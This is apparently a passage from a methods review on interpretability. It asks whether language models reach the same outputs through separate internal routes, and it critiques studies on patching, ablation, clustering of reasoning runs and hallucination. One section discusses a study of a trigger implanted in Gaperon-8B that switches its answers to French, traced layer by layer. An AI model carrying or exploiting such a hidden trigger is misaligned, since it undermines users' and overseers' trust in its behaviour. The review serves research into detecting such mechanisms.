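The result can depend on the layer at which we intervene. Suppose the model refuses some requests because of an alarming word and others because of their subject, and both routes activate the same refusal signal by layer 20. Removing a word detector at layer 10 would stop only the first kind of refusal, while removing the refusal signal at layer 25 would stop both. Patching activations between the groups would likewise fail at layer 10 and succeed at layer 25. Two groups can therefore respond the same way to interventions in late layers even if they use separate routes, so we should repeat the test at many layers.

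Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found separate routes that partly merge in three models that accept both images and text. The models did five tasks, each in an image version and a text version, such as counting objects in a picture or in a written list. The researchers divided each circuit into the parts that process the data, the question and the final token, where the answer appears. After correction for chance, the image and text circuits shared almost no components in the data part, 12% in the question part and 38% in the final-token part.

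They then exchanged these parts between the two circuits. Exchanging the parts for the data sharply reduced performance, while exchanging those for the question or the final token had little effect. The result for the question is especially useful because the two circuits' question parts did the same job despite an overlap of only 12%.

Separation in early layers is easy to find when the inputs differ as much as a picture and a list, since the model has to process them differently. For refusals, a difference would be better evidence of separate routes if it persisted into the layers that determine whether the model refuses, because one that disappears once the model has processed the wording might only reflect the prompt.

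Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced an unusual path through a model's layers to an ordinary output in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, had trained it to switch from English to French after a trigger of three Latin words. The model favoured French after 98% of English prompts when the trigger's nine tokens were in the right order, but after only 12% when they were shuffled.

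By patching parts of triggered runs into runs with a corrupted trigger, the researchers found three stages:

- In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
- The information then stays at the last token through the middle layers. Probes trained to separate French from English mostly classify the state as English there.
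- In the last layer, a component called the MLP, which processes each token separately, converts the information into a preference for French. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The same probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. By this measure, the two kinds of run therefore follow different paths and converge at the end. The intervention was essential because, judging by the probes alone, the trigger would have seemed to stop mattering in the middle layers. Replacing the last token's state with one from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the shift towards French, even in those layers.

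However, the ordinary French runs started from French text and the triggered runs from English text, so the probes may have detected the language of the prompt. English prompts that ask for a French answer would make a fairer comparison. The patching traced only triggered runs, so it could not show whether ordinary French depends on the same last-layer component. Kulumba and colleagues compared runs whose types they already knew and did not cluster them.

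### Patched states unlike any natural state

A patched run can reach the expected outcome through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common interventions often create hidden states outside the natural range, and these states can activate otherwise inactive pathways. Patching across groups carries this risk because it inserts a hidden state from one route into a run that follows another.

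Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off after an intervention showed which successes had depended on them. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state identified these false successes less well than guessing would (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). Checking that a patched state looks natural therefore doesn't rule out a false success.

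Their own test restricts neurons in later layers to the values they take in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

The risk that an intervention succeeds by pushing neurons outside their usual range seems to depend on the method. Some researchers train an algorithm to find the direction in a hidden state that best changes the output. When Liu and Chen used this method on models with added pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of successful interventions on the pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. Copying whole hidden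 states from real runs is probably a safer way to test routes than searching for a direction that changes the output.

The corrupted run can be unnatural too. Kulumba and colleagues usually corrupted the trigger with random noise. In 6 of 10 examples, this made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or similar text. Restoring the last token's state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect after this corruption, but 47% when they instead replaced the trigger with common English words.

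### Backup components and unequal removals

Removing a component can make others appear to compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation as the gap between the expected and the actual effect of the removal. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. A group that stays at 85% after we remove set A may therefore still use set A in ordinary runs.

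It is tempting to call the component that takes over a second route. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different explanation. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a false or true counterpart. If a component has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its counterpart, they set it to

$$a_\lambda = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

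At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, at $\lambda = 0$ the difference between true and false is gone, and at $\lambda = -1$ the component has its counterpart's value. Lowering $\lambda$ in the one or two neurons that mattered most changed the contributions of later components roughly linearly. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. In 52 of them, the contribution to the correct answer rose as the main signal weakened.

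Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components are counterweights, meaning that they already oppose the main signal in ordinary runs and that removing the signal lifts that opposition. The sample consists of components associated with words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Still, a component that becomes more helpful after a removal need not belong to a separate route.

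The same work describes a problem with the double dissociation. Setting a component to zero or to its average removes a different amount of signal from each prompt. Suppose a component has the value 10 in group 1, which contains 90% of the runs, and 0 in group 2. Its average is 9, so replacing it with the average changes it by 1 in group 1 and by 9 in group 2. Group 2 could then seem to depend more on the component only because it received the larger change.

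We could make the removals comparable by pairing each refused prompt with a similar one that the model answers and using the same values of $\lambda$ in both groups. If removing set A still prevents refusal only in group 1, and removing set B only in group 2, unequal removals are unlikely to explain the difference.

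## Different routes to the same correct answer in mathematics and science problems

Sampling one problem many times removes the most obvious source of false groups, differences between prompts. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) did this in *SliceGraph* for 954 pairs of one problem and one model. They did not disable any part of the models, so their results can be evidence for routes only in the descriptive sense.

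The 318 problems come from four recent mathematics competitions and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, all from the Qwen3 family or derived from it, attempted each problem 64 times.

### Turning runs into a graph

A run averages about 10,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues cut it into slices of 256. For each slice they recorded which neurons (units inside a layer's MLP) were most active, instead of the hidden states. At every token they took the 2,000 most active neurons across all layers. They added up each neuron's activity over 32 tokens, listed the 500 neurons with the highest totals, and combined eight of these lists into one slice. They then discarded the activity values, so each slice is a set of neurons.

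The distance between two slices is one minus the Jaccard overlap of their active neurons, which is how Franco and colleagues compared circuits. Suppose the active neurons are {1, 2, 3, 4} in slice A, {3, 4, 5, 6} in slice B and {2, 3, 4, 5} in slice C. A and B share two of their six distinct neurons, so their distance is 0.67. C shares three of five with each of them, so its distance from both is 0.40.

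Two slices get a link if each is among the other's six nearest neighbours. Even a very unusual slice has six nearest neighbours, but it is seldom among theirs, so it gets few links.

The next step divides the graph into *biconnected components*, or blocks. A block is a group of slices that stays connected when any one of them is removed, and to which no more slices can be added without losing that property. If slices 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and so are slices 3, 4 and 5, removing slice 3 cuts the graph in two, so there are two blocks that meet at slice 3. Chen and colleagues interpret such meeting points as forks in the reasoning. They ignore blocks of only two slices, which reduces the average number of blocks per case from 575 to about 50.

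Human judgements agreed well with the blocks. Two annotators, who did not know which blocks the slices came from, read 72 pairs of slices and judged whether both slices in each pair carried out the same reasoning operation. In half the pairs, both slices came from the same block, and in the other half they came from different blocks at similar positions. One annotator's judgements matched the blocks for 89% of pairs, and the other's for 90%.

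### Turning visited blocks into families

Each run $r$ now becomes the set $S_r$ of blocks it visits, without their order or the number of visits. The similarity of two runs is a weighted version of the same overlap:

$$J(r,r') = \frac{\sum_{b\in S_r\cap S_{r'}}\omega_b}{\sum_{b\in S_r\cup S_{r'}}\omega_b}, \qquad \omega_b = \frac{1}{\max(c_b,\,0.01)},$$

where $c_b$ is the share of runs that visit block $b$. Rare blocks therefore count for more.

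Suppose all 64 runs visit block A, 32 visit B, 8 visit C and 16 visit D. The weights are 1, 2, 8 and 4. If one run visits A, B and C and another visits A, B and D, their similarity is

$$J = \frac{1+2}{1+2+8+4} = 0.20,$$

compared with 0.50 if all blocks counted equally. A third run that visits only A and C has a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, to the first, because they share a rare block.

The weighting can also separate runs for a trivial reason. If only the first run visited C, the weight of C would be 64, and the similarity between the two runs would fall to 3/71, or 0.04. Chen and colleagues drop links with a similarity below 0.05, so this one detour would remove the link.

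They group the correct runs with the *Louvain* method, which looks for groups with more link weight inside them than chance would produce. It tries to maximise the *modularity*

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{r,r'}\Big(J(r,r') - \gamma\,\frac{k_r k_{r'}}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(r,r'),$$

where $k_r$ is the total weight of run $r$'s links, $m$ is the total weight of all links, and $\delta$ is 1 for runs in the same group and 0 otherwise. Louvain starts with every run in its own group and moves runs between groups as long as this raises $Q$. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats. A higher *resolution* $\gamma$ favours more and smaller groups, and the standard setting is 1.

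Chen and colleagues call the resulting groups *process families*. Two correct runs from different families are *process isomers*, a term borrowed from chemistry, where isomers have the same formula but different structures.

### How often correct runs split

The correct runs formed two or more families in 85.5% of the 954 cases, and the average was 4.66 families per case. In the 834 cases with enough correct runs to compare, an average of 76.6% of pairs of correct runs were in different families. This second figure adds little to the first, since five families of equal size would put about 80% of pairs in different families.

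Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models. The table gives the percentage of cases with several families, followed by the average number of families.

| Model | All problems | GPQA science questions | HMMT 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 89.3% / 5.14 | 92.4% / 5.50 | 76.7% / 3.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86.2% / 4.61 | 85.9% / 4.60 | 70.0% / 3.57 |
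| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.1% / 4.21 | 87.9% / 4.72 | 50.0% / 2.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.3% / 3.98 | 82.3% / 3.98 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.6% / 4.64 | 88.4% / 4.56 | 86.7% / 4.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 67.3% / 3.18 | 86.4% / 4.18 | 13.3% / 0.47 |

The Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter model resemble the original three. Splitting is weaker in the 72-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to its solving many competition problems almost deterministically. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model averaged 0.47 families per problem on the HMMT problems, and a single correct run should count as one family. At least 20 of the 30 problems therefore seem to have had no correct run.

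More than half of the problems are science questions, where a run counts as correct if it picks the right letter out of four. Some of those families may therefore consist of flawed reasoning or lucky guesses.

### A method that almost always finds several families

Most of the cases without several families had too few correct runs. Of the 834 cases with enough correct runs, 816 (97.8%) split into several families. When Chen and colleagues drew only four correct runs per case, 82.1% of cases still split. With eight runs, 99.7% split, and with 16, all of them did. The average number of families rose from 2.3 with four runs to 3.3 with eight and 4.4 with 16.

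Perhaps nearly every problem does have several routes. But a method that divides a single noisy route into families would give the same numbers, so a lot depends on the controls. There are five:

| Control | What it randomises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | which nodes have links, keeping each node's number of links | real modularity is far higher (median z-score 35.5) |
| Rewiring by block type | links, keeping the mix of block types | stress test only |
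| Family shuffle | which run belongs to which family | transitions differ more between real families in 80.9% of cases |
| Time shuffle | the order of states within a run | stress test only |
| Correctness shuffle | which runs count as correct | regions linked to success break up more often than with the real labels |

Only the first control tests whether the families exist. Its z-score is also less precise than it appears, because Chen and colleagues used three random seeds for each kind of rewiring, so the standard deviation behind each z-score seems to come from only three rewired graphs.

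### Is rewiring a fair null for one noisy route?

The argument in this subsection is analysis, not a result from *SliceGraph*. Suppose a model has one route, and its correct runs vary gradually along it, for instance in how much checking they include. If 60 runs are evenly spaced on a line, each with equal links to the ten nearest runs on either side, the line has no gaps that would divide the runs into separate groups.

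With $\gamma = 1$, keeping all the runs together gives a modularity of 0. Cutting the line into two equal parts gives 0.40, three parts 0.46 and four parts 0.44. Louvain would therefore report about three families and place 68% of pairs of runs in different families.

This single route would also pass the rewiring control easily. If run A resembles B, and B resembles C, then A usually resembles C too, so similar runs form dense neighbourhoods. Rewiring destroys these neighbourhoods, and the best modularity of a rewired version would be only about 0.2. The control rules out links with no structure, but a continuous spread of runs is structured even when it contains no separate routes.

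A fairer null would simulate runs from one route and put them through the whole procedure. In a simple version, each simulated run would visit each block with the same probability as the real runs, and the number of blocks per run would also match. A stricter version would also let the runs vary gradually, as on the line. If real cases had more families or higher modularity than these simulations, that would be much better evidence of separate routes.

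If families had clear gaps between them, we would expect a range of resolution settings to give roughly the same grouping. In the real data, the share of pairs in different families rose from 37% at a resolution of 0.5 to 77% at 1, 87% at 1.5 and 92% at 2. The share also rises for the line, but by less, with the best equal division giving 51% at 0.5, 68% at 1 and 76% at 2. Changing the cut-off for links had little effect at a resolution of 1, where the share stayed between 74% and 79%.

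### Unstable membership

Chen and colleagues also tested the families on held-out runs. They built the blocks from 32 of the 64 runs and assigned each slice of the other 32 to the block of its nearest neighbour among the first 32. They then grouped the correct held-out runs by the blocks they visited, which gave several families in 91% of cases.

However, the held-out grouping often differed from the grouping based on all 64 in which runs it put together. The median normalised mutual information between the two was only 0.24, and part of that could be due to chance, since two unrelated groupings of 25 runs into five and three equal families would average a little over 0.1. Chen and colleagues accept that the exact families are unstable and use the test only to show that several families are present. For the reasons above, the presence of several families is weak evidence on its own.

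An earlier split-half test has the same limitation. In 97.2% of cases, both halves of the runs formed several families, but the halves contained different runs, so the test could not show whether any particular run would stay in the same family.

### Families and strategies

Annotators provide the best evidence that the families mean something. They read pairs of correct runs from eight cases and judged whether both runs used the same high-level strategy. For the main annotator, the judgements were:

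| Pair of runs | Same strategy | Different strategy | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| Different families | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Excluding uncertain pairs, runs in the same family shared a strategy 94.4% of the time, while runs in different families used different strategies only 47.6% of the time. Families are therefore related to strategy, but runs in different families often use the same strategy. In one pair with different strategies, from an HMMT problem, one run began with numerical work and the other with theory.

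The sample is small and probably favours the method, because Chen and colleagues chose cases with at least four families and at least five forks. They suggest that the families capture finer differences than strategies do. That may be true, but instability would also split runs that use the same strategy, and the low agreement on held-out runs makes that explanation plausible.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also counted fewer strategies than *SliceGraph* counted families. It used a language model to group correct solutions by strategy, after checking the model's judgements against 80 pairs labelled by people. All 469 problems had at least three workable strategies, but 16 correct solutions covered 1.5 to 2.3 on average, depending on which model wrote them and how it was trained. *SliceGraph* found 4.4 families for 16 correct runs. The comparison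 is rough because the models and problems differ.

Strategy labels can also be fairly reproducible. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), two language models separately grouped summaries of solutions to 123 competition problems, and their groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.72. Both models used the same summaries, though, which is an easier test than forming the groups from new runs.

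Length is another possible explanation for the families. Chen and colleagues report a "between-family length-variance ratio" of 0.46, which seems to be the share of the variation in length that lies between families. Dividing 40 runs at random into five families would give a ratio of only about 0.10 on average. Chen and colleagues nonetheless treat the 0.46 as evidence against a length effect, partly because the ratio rises to 0.70 when they include two-slice blocks.

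A difference in length can make two runs look less similar even if they use the same method. Suppose a short run visits five blocks, and a long run visits the same five and then 15 others while checking its answer. With equal weights, their similarity is 5/20, or 0.25, although both may have solved the problem in the same way. The annotators compared pairs of similar length, but the headline percentages are not matched for length.

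### Does the choice of representation matter?

Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with other ways of describing or comparing slices. Cosine similarity on the same sets of neurons gave nearly the same results. With 50 principal components, the average number of families fell from 4.2–5.1, depending on the model, to 3.0–3.4. With text embeddings, vectors meant to represent a passage's meaning, only 21 of the 954 cases produced a usable graph, probably because slices about the same problem have such similar content that their embeddings are too alike for this kind of graph.

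They conclude that the sets of neurons preserve the routes best. But they judge quality partly by how many families survive, which assumes that the extra families are real. By that measure, two principal components would be better than 50, which gave fewer families in all three models. We need cases with known routes to judge which representation is more accurate.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and many sets of numbers have several distinct solutions. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 204 such problems and measured how well the similarity between two responses predicted whether both used the same type of solution. The AUROC was 0.58 using hidden states averaged over the whole response and 0.57 using text embeddings, both barely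 better than guessing. It was 0.92 using hidden states averaged over only the final answer.

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the final answer in this game is the arithmetic expression itself, so its tokens contain the solution. The first result is a good reason not to average over a whole run. *SliceGraph* doesn't, and running it on these responses would show whether its families match the known types of solution.

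### Do families move differently?

The family shuffle concerns the order of steps, which the families themselves ignore. Chen and colleagues gave each slice a state based on three things: its block's role in the graph (such as a trunk that many runs share), whether it came early, midway or late in the run, and whether its block belonged to a region associated with success. For each family $f$ they estimated the probability $P_f(i,j)$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The difference between two families is

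$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2|\mathcal S|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal S}\sum_j \big|P_f(i,j)-P_{f'}(i,j)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of states. If one family moves from a state to X 70% of the time and to Y 30% of the time, while another is evenly divided, the difference for that state is 0.2.

In 80.9% of 403 cases, the real families differed from each other more than 95% of the shuffled families did. The figure was 77.4% when the comparison included only states that both families visited, so the result does not come only from families visiting different states.

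However, this comparison resembles clustering data and then running a t-test between the clusters. Louvain grouped the runs into families by the blocks they visit, and the hidden states also depend on those blocks. Even if the runs formed one continuous spread, families cut from it would probably differ more than shuffled families.

The regions associated with success need similar caution. To find them, Chen and colleagues scored each block by whether the paths through it led to correct answers more often than average, spread the scores to neighbouring blocks, and kept the top quarter of the positive ones. These blocks formed several separate regions in 67.6% of 479 cases. With shuffled correctness labels, this rose to 85.4%, so finding several regions is not evidence of several ways to succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the regions as descriptive.

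### Asking for a different approach

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) could compare their clusters with the approaches they had requested. They recorded one solution to each of 3,800 problems from eight models. They described each solution by combining the average activity of the model's components with a measure based on gradients, which reflect how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. They then clustered these descriptions with k-means, separately for each model and source of problems.

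The groups matched the problems' topics only weakly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.10, compared with 0.38 for groups based on the text of the same solutions. Two language models found a specific shared approach in 82% and 77% of the groups, but in 6% and 11% of control sets drawn from other groups.

A structural test in the same study gives much weaker evidence. The groups had better silhouette scores than 200 random partitions in every case, but k-means would beat random partitions even on data from a single bell curve. The researchers also set a minimum of five groups, and for one source the best number was five in all eight models.

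In the most relevant test, each model was asked to solve 50 problems with different approaches and with reworded instructions. When asked for different approaches, the models gave solutions to the same problem that fell into different groups for 60 to 96% of problems, depending on the model. For seven of the eight models, the solution stayed in its original group 70 to 84% of the time when the prompt was reworded.

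These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts a problem if any two of its solutions differ, while the second counts single rewordings. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28% of rewordings changed the group. If a problem's two rewordings changed the group independently, at least one would do so for 48% of problems. It is fairer to compare this 48% with the 64% for different approaches. The difference still suggests an effect of approach, though a smaller one. Requesting a particular approach may also change a solution's length and notation.

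### Maps made from text and answers

*Global CoT Analysis* also maps reasoning, but without using the model's internal activity. It sampled up to 1,000 runs of one prompt and grouped similar statements, so each run became a walk through a graph. A coarser version used a language model to list the main strategies and their typical keywords, then labelled parts of each run by those keywords. On test problems whose possible solutions were known beforehand, the graphs had the expected shapes. When the problem was to find the smallest value of $x^2+y^2$ given $x+y=10$, several methods led to the same key step, $x=y$.

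One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A model can convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two, or count four binary digits for each base-16 digit and remove the leading zero. Many runs switched between these methods several times, often to check their work. A single family label for each run would hide this switching. Since *SliceGraph* keeps only the set of visited blocks, without their order, it might also fail to distinguish a run that solves the problem one way and checks it the other way from a run that does the reverse.

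Text is also an imperfect guide to strategy. Lee and colleagues found that rewording alone could push two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) clustered the text of 2,000 reasoning traces about logic problems and found no clean groups, with a best silhouette score of only 0.088.

Other text-based maps have different purposes. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) joins passages into reasoning steps and draws the dependencies between them. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) measures the geometry of a sequence of text embeddings, and its limitations section distinguishes this geometry from the logical structure of the reasoning. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) represent runs of AI agents using embeddings of the agents' actions and the responses they receive. They predict whether a run will succeed or fail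 with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but this doesn't distinguish different routes to the same outcome.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, instead use distances to the possible answers of a multiple-choice question. After each step of reasoning, they measure how surprising the model finds each answer $c$:

$$d(s,c) = p(c\mid s)^{-1/|c|},$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $|c|$ is the answer's length in tokens. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.5 gives a distance of 2, and a probability of 0.1 gives 10. They scale the distances to add up to 1 and plot them in two dimensions. Wrong runs tended to settle on an answer earlier than correct ones.

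These distances have the same weakness as the committor. Two runs that solve a problem by different methods may be equally confident in each answer at every stage, and would then follow the same line on the map.

### Comparing runs within one question

In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show why it matters to hold the question fixed. They trained probes to predict from an early hidden state whether a run would end in the correct answer. On three benchmarks, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.72 across different questions, but between 0.51 and 0.55 when they had to rank correct and wrong runs of the same question. Much of what the probes had detected was probably the question's difficulty.

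He and colleagues then divided each run into phases by relative progress and, for each phase, learned a separate direction that distinguishes correct from wrong runs of one question. Phase labels matched the groups of hidden states better than step numbers did, with normalised mutual information of 0.53 against 0.36. However, the phase result came from runs of one question and the step result from runs of many, so the comparison changed the range of questions as well as the labels.

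He and colleagues also added the learned directions to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it wrote. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6%, and 38.7% of wrong runs became correct. The directions can therefore affect the outcome. But they did not divide the correct runs into families, so it is unclear whether a corrected run switched to another route or only avoided a mistake on the route it was already following.

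## Hallucination and refusal: the evidence for separate routes

Sampling one prompt many times also works for studying hallucinations, as long as the model answers correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used this design with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers.

Akarlar wrote 61 prompts to provoke errors in different ways. Fourteen call for facts ("The capital of Myanmar is a city called"), 14 contain a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") and 22 mention invented things, such as a "Krasnov Effect" in physics. The other 11 involve popular misconceptions, arithmetic or facts that take two steps to work out. The model completed each prompt 20 times, and a program searched each completion for expected words and labelled it correct, hallucinated or neither.

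For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. The share of hallucinated completions estimates the committor for hallucination at the end of the prompt, which is the probability that a run continuing from there will hallucinate. The estimate is one half for the Amazon prompt, which gave ten completions of each kind. All 20 runs of a prompt start from the same hidden states, so those states can set the probability of hallucination, but the randomly drawn tokens determine which runs hallucinate.

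### Where true and false completions part

Akarlar compared the average next-token probabilities of the correct and hallucinated runs. These averages were necessarily identical before the first token, but right after it they differed clearly for 23 of the 25 prompts in this analysis. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a hallucination almost at once.

For some prompts, the separation between true and hallucinated runs is close to trivial. The first word of a completion of the Myanmar prompt is already the answer: one starts with "Naypyidaw", the capital, and another with "Yangon", the largest city. Any two runs that start with different tokens also have different inputs from then on, whether or not either is true. Splitting the hallucinated runs by their first token would probably produce a gap at the same step, and comparing the two gaps would show how much of the separation depends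 on whether the answer is true. Akarlar accepts that the method measures the consequences of the first difference between runs and not its cause.

The comparison has only two groups, true and false runs. To look for different routes to hallucination, we would have to cluster the false runs of one prompt. Akarlar kept the hidden states of six runs of each kind per prompt, which is too few for clustering, but the same design with several hundred samples would suit it well.

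### Corrupting and correcting runs

For eight of the 27 prompts, Akarlar copied a hidden state from a hallucinated run into a correct run of the same prompt, just after the first token, and let the model continue. At the most effective layer, this turned 87.5% of correct runs into hallucinations. Copying in the other direction corrected at most 33.3% of hallucinated runs. Akarlar interprets this difference as evidence that hallucination is an *attractor basin*, a region of hidden states that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

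Each percentage comes from 24 trials, and each peak is the best of 28 layers. The averages over all layers were 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for correction. If every layer had exactly these average rates and the trials were independent, some layer would still reach 87.5% corruption in more than half of such experiments, and the same is true of 33.3% correction. The paper also reports the same test, a patch at layer 20 just after the first token, in several places with different results:

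| Part of the study | Correct runs corrupted | False runs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 87.5% | 20.8% |
| Comparison of steps | 58–67% | 29.2% |
| Comparison of patch lengths | 58.3% | 12.5% |
| Comparison with controls | not given | 33.3% |

Akarlar concludes that correction needs a sustained intervention, because patching four steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. But elsewhere in the study, patching a single step also achieved 33.3%.

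A bigger problem is that corruption has no baseline, because the controls, such as patches from other prompts, cover only correction. When Akarlar drew new completions without any patch, only 10.4% were correct, and the rest were hallucinated or unclassified. A patch that only restarted the sampling could therefore appear to corrupt most correct runs and would correct about a tenth of the false ones. These rates are not far from the reported averages of 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for correction, so the asymmetry may reflect how often these prompts lead to hallucinations without a patch.

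### Five clusters before the first word

Akarlar also clustered the prompts by the hidden state of each prompt's last token at layer 15, before the model had written anything. Akarlar reduced these hidden states to 20 principal components and ran k-means with five clusters.

| Cluster | Prompts | Mean hallucination rate | Kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6 | 0.07 | 6 factual |
| Computation | 4 | 0.09 | 4 arithmetic |
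| Reasoning | 15 | 0.30 | 8 factual, 4 two-step, 2 invented, 1 misconception |
| Saddle | 13 | 0.46 | 13 false premise |
| Narrative | 23 | 0.83 | 20 invented, 2 misconception, 1 false premise |

The clusters explained 55% of the variance in the hallucination rate. Because the clustering used one hidden state per prompt, it grouped prompts rather than paths, so it cannot show that one outcome has several routes. The clusters might still show that the model has a few distinct ways of processing a prompt, which Akarlar calls regimes. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states reflect the kind of prompt Akarlar wrote.

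Akarlar's six original categories existed before the experiment, and they predict the hallucination rate better than the clusters do, explaining 75% of its variance in the published counts for each prompt. A linear probe on the same states predicted the rate with a correlation of 0.78 across all prompts, but only −0.05 among the prompts about invented things and −0.20 among those with false premises. The overall correlation was already 0.62 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing.

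Among the factual prompts, the correlation was 0.45 (p = 0.066), and even this may come from wording. The prompts use three kinds of sentence, about presidents, capitals and chemical elements, and the kind of sentence alone explains 38% of the variance in their rates. A probe that detected only the kind of sentence could therefore reach a correlation of about 0.6.

Akarlar chose five clusters because that number explained the most variance in the hallucination rate, so the 55% is the best of several attempts. With six clusters, the explained variance fell to 40%. The silhouette score gives no reason to prefer five, since it rose steadily from 0.13 with two clusters to 0.26 with five and 0.31 with six, the largest number tried.

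The "retrieval" cluster may contain only prompts from one template. Six of the factual prompts ask about a US president by number ("The 14th President of the United States"). Their hallucination rates have a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and none of the six gave both outcomes at least twice. All of this matches the figures reported for the cluster, but Akarlar does not list its members, so this is an inference. If it is right, the low hallucination rate is misleading, because the program could classify only 11 of the 120 completions, and nine of those were hallucinations.

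### Three types defined by their prompts

*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) starts from a theory that divides hallucinations into three types. A model may drift because the context is too weak, commit to the wrong meaning of an ambiguous context, or meet a combination of ideas that its training did not cover. Korun wrote 30 prompts for each type, such as "The", "The bank announced record levels of" and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". GPT-2 small continued all 90 prompts in each of 20 runs.

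Korun whitened the last layer's hidden state for every generated token and measured its cosine similarity to the nearest of 40 cluster centres, which came from the model's continuations of ordinary prompts. The theory predicts that this similarity will be highest for ambiguous prompts and lowest for unfamiliar ones. The averages followed this order, at 0.180 for ambiguous, 0.172 for weak and 0.168 for unfamiliar prompts.

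The differences were small. After correction for multiple tests, ambiguous and unfamiliar prompts differed significantly in 8 of 20 runs, ambiguous and weak prompts in 3, and weak and unfamiliar prompts in 1. Ambiguous prompts scored higher than unfamiliar ones in all 20 runs, but every run used the same prompts, so this does not show that new prompts would give the same result.

That limitation can be serious. Another of Korun's measures, based on entropy, separated weak from unfamiliar prompts in 13 of 20 runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only one run with 30. The false result came from the choice of prompts, so repeating the generation with the same prompts could not have exposed it.

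Korun did not check whether the continuations were false, and a continuation of "The" need not be a hallucination. The study therefore compares kinds of prompt, and vocabulary could explain the differences between them. In the earlier *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun looked up the fixed vector that GPT-2 assigns to each token before any processing. The lengths of these vectors alone separated unfamiliar from ambiguous prompts in 14 of 20 runs after correction.

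### Basins assumed in advance

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) also uses the idea of basins, and allows for several when a question invites several popular misconceptions. This comes closer to a claim about routes, but the proof assumes most of what a search for routes would have to establish. It assumes that hallucinated states come from a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions, one for each misconception, with equal weights and equal spread. The paper then derives the probability that a state belongs to each basin, which is the responsibility of that mixture component. We can calculate this probability for any set of centres, including centres that k-means has placed inside a single group.

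As evidence for separate routes to hallucination, one paper fits a Gaussian mixture to the final-layer states of hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. It describes the clusters as compact, well separated and matched to distinct misconceptions, but does not report the number of components, a measure of fit or a comparison with a single Gaussian. Answers to questions about different subjects could form such clusters even if the model goes wrong in the same way on all of them.

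Most of the reported numbers measure how well true answers can be separated from false ones. In three of the four smaller models, the AUROC was 1.00 on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue and at least 0.98 on the short questions of HaluEval. However, the prompt templates for both benchmarks already contain an answer, so the models seem to have read supplied answers instead of writing their own. In Llama-3.2-1B, the perfect score came from layer 1, where the model is very unlikely to have checked a multi-step answer. The true and false answers probably differ in some superficial way, such as length.

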